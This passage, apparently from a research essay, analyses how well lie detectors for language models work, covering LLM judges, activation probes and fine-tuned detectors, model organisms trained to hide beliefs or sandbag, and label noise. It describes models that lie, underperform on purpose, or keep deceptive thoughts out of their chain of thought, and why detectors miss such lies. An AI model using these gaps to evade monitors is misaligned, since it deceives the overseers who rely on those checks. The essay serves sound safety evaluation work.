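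Using different judges also helps less than it might seem. EleutherAI researchers collected 60 trivia questions that a Gemma model reliably answered correctly and 60 that it reliably got wrong. They attached the same apology for not knowing the answer to every question. The apology was a lie for the questions Gemma could answer and honest for the others, so its wording could not show which it was. Three judges from different model families still achieved AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76.

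The judges were apparently relying on their own knowledge. A judge model's own ability to answer the question predicted the label even better, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from much the same text, so what one knows, another probably knows too. When either the judge or Gemma didn't know an answer, the other didn't know it about 96% of the time, compared with roughly 23% of questions overall. If judges share gaps in their knowledge with the model they are judging, they probably share them with each other, so a panel of three judges would often be wrong about the same questions.

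### Whether the lies are lies

The calculations so far treat the measured error rates as the true ones, but they only measure agreement with the labels, which may be wrong.

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of open-weight model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Some creators had only checked that the model behaved as intended, which it might do without holding the belief. The creators of one set trained to do badly on tests say their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". A lie detector that finds no lies in these models may therefore be working correctly, because the models may not be lying.

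Many of these organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose statements about itself are unreliable. Without any special training, it falsely reported having a hidden objective in response to four of the researchers' 22 questions.

Benchmarks have similar problems. One widely used set of lies comes from multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects, which a model answers correctly in a neutral setting and wrongly when the request sounds harmful. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct. It disagreed with the marked answer in 34% of cases labelled as lies and 13% of cases labelled as honest. The checker may also make mistakes, and the researchers are unsure how much the errors in the marked answers affect published results.

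We can estimate how much they might matter. Let e₁ be the share of "lies" that are really honest and e₀ the share of "honest" answers that are really lies. If the detector's errors are unrelated to the labelling errors, then

measured J = true J × (1 − e₁ − e₀),

where J is Youden's J. If every disagreement meant a wrong label, the factor would be 1 − 0.34 − 0.13 = 0.53. A perfect detector would then have a measured balanced accuracy of about 0.77, and one with a true balanced accuracy of 0.65 would score 0.58.

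Cleaning the labels is difficult. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples comparing what a model said under pressure with what it said when asked neutrally. When they had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, about 25% of them changed. The researchers say they find even their best labels hard to trust.

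Labelling errors shrink the measured gap only if they are unrelated to the detector's errors. If the labels and the detector rely on the same cue, the measured gap can be too large. Cooney and colleagues admit that this applies to their judge. To make sure their organisms were lying, they kept only cases in which the chain of thought clearly showed the hidden belief. They then tested a judge that reads the chain of thought. The test therefore excluded lies that left no trace there, which the judge would have been most likely to miss.

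The results on prompted lies show that the judge depends heavily on the model's written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was above 0.90 for most models, but only between 0.52 and 0.60 for four older ones that don't write out their reasoning first. The 0.82 result is therefore good evidence that a judge can recognise a lie when the model writes down that it is lying, but poor evidence that it can do so when a model has learned to keep such thoughts out of its reasoning.

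The researchers see no easy way around this. Proving that a model believes something other than what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so people can verify only the lies they already have some way to detect. The researchers also checked that the beliefs had effects beyond the training examples. For instance, a model that believes the user is a woman should choose feminine endings when it translates a sentence into French. The gender organisms acted on the hidden belief in 60% of such cases for one base model and 78% for the other, and the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. This is better evidence than earlier studies had, but it doesn't prove that the belief was present in every answer labelled as a lie.

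### One score for several kinds of lie

A gap measured on one kind of lie may not exist for another. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on a Mistral model and tested them on four kinds of lie. These are the AUROCs of their logistic-regression probe at an early and a later layer. The last column is for a probe that was trained on part of the same dataset and reads the later layer after a follow-up question asks whether the last response was deceptive.

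| What the model lies about | Early layer | Later layer | Trained on the same lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, after instructions to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| The answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The ordinary probe is fairly good at detecting one kind of lie but strongly misleading about another, where it scores honest answers higher than lies in 87% of pairs. Its eight results average 0.47, so someone who saw only the average would think the probe was guessing.

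The last column suggests that the activations contain information about all four kinds of lie, and that the ordinary probe learned to use the wrong part of it. A probe trained and tested on the same dataset may be picking up accidental cues in that dataset, so these scores are an optimistic upper bound. Training on a wider mix of lies wasn't a simple fix. Moustafa and colleagues compared training sets containing fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or all three, and the full mix was never the best. They ran no significance tests, so the small differences between training sets deserve little weight, but the lack of tests matters little for a gap as large as the one between 0.84 and 0.13.

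Al Zami and colleagues offer a likely reason for the reversal. When models lie about whether they know a hazardous answer, they nearly always deny knowing it, with replies such as "I do not know the answer." For a Llama model, 125 of 139 lies were denials. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 on this dataset, without using the model's internals. A probe that scores denials as honest would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.08.

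They also compared lies with honest denials that had exactly the same wording. Their main detectors used the difference between a model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. On Llama's identical replies, these detectors did no better at the model's middle layer than randomly chosen directions might. Most of their gap on the full dataset apparently came from detecting denials, honest or not.

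Hopkins and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they fine-tuned Gemma models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but was only 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds, barely better than simply asking the model. Assuming normally distributed scores and equal error rates, a flag would raise the probability of a lie from 5% to about 27% for the familiar kinds and to 9% or 10% for the new ones.

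For an unfamiliar kind of lie, the likelihood ratio is unknown and may be below 1, in which case a flag is evidence of honesty. EleutherAI ran five probes on a varied collection of deception datasets, and each probe did significantly worse than chance on at least one dataset. Someone who uses a detector on a model with unknown secrets should therefore allow for the whole range of results across datasets, which is usually much wider than the confidence interval for any one dataset.

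### Small, medium and large gaps

Researchers often summarise a gap in a word. Cohen, the psychologist whose definition of effect size Williams quotes, suggested calling a difference between two averages small at 0.2 standard deviations, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8. In 2000, András Vargha and Harold Delaney proposed matching labels for AUROC, with cut-offs at 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71. Under the normal assumption, these are the same three effects on a different scale:

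| Label | Separation d | AUROC | Best balanced accuracy | TPR at 1% FPR | After a flag, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 2% | 6% |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 3% | 7% |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 6% | 9% |

(The last column uses the best threshold for balanced accuracy, where the two error rates are equal.)

People's 54% accuracy at judging lies is a small effect on this scale, which seems fair. But a classifier that separates lies from truths by 0.8 standard deviations, a "large" effect, misses 94% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. If the threshold is set so that the two error rates are equal, a flag raises the probability of a lie only from 5% to 9%. The labels come from research that compares groups of people, where a difference of that size can be a striking finding even though it is a poor basis for judging a single case.

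The labels also depend on the metric. The Apollo probe's AUROC of 0.75 on the trained organisms is large by Vargha and Delaney's standard. Its balanced accuracy on the same organisms is 0.52, which is below the level for a small effect, and Cooney and colleagues call it near chance.

Shared labels such as "small" and "medium" still have advantages. Without them, authors are free to choose flattering adjectives. AISI's description of 62% accuracy as "near-chance" would have been harder to justify if the field had agreed that an AUROC of 0.62 lies between small and medium. Shared labels also help readers who don't know how to interpret an AUROC of 0.64, and researchers can use them as a starting point for planning a study when nobody knows what effect to expect.

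The argument against labels such as "large" is that whether a gap is large depends on how the classifier is used. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 could be very useful for choosing which thousand transcripts to read, but nearly useless for deciding whether one particular answer is a lie. Detectors E and F would get the same label, although a flag from E means something quite different from a flag from F. Labels might even do harm if researchers come to treat "large" as a standard to pass, as many treat p < 0.05.

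The second case seems stronger for safety research, where the intended use is usually known. Cooney and colleagues' two hopes are more informative than Cohen's three sizes because each refers to a possible use of the result. A word like "large" does little harm if the paper names the scale and gives the consequence, as in "The AUROC of 0.71 is large by Vargha and Delaney's convention, but at a 1% false-positive rate the detector caught only 6% of lies."
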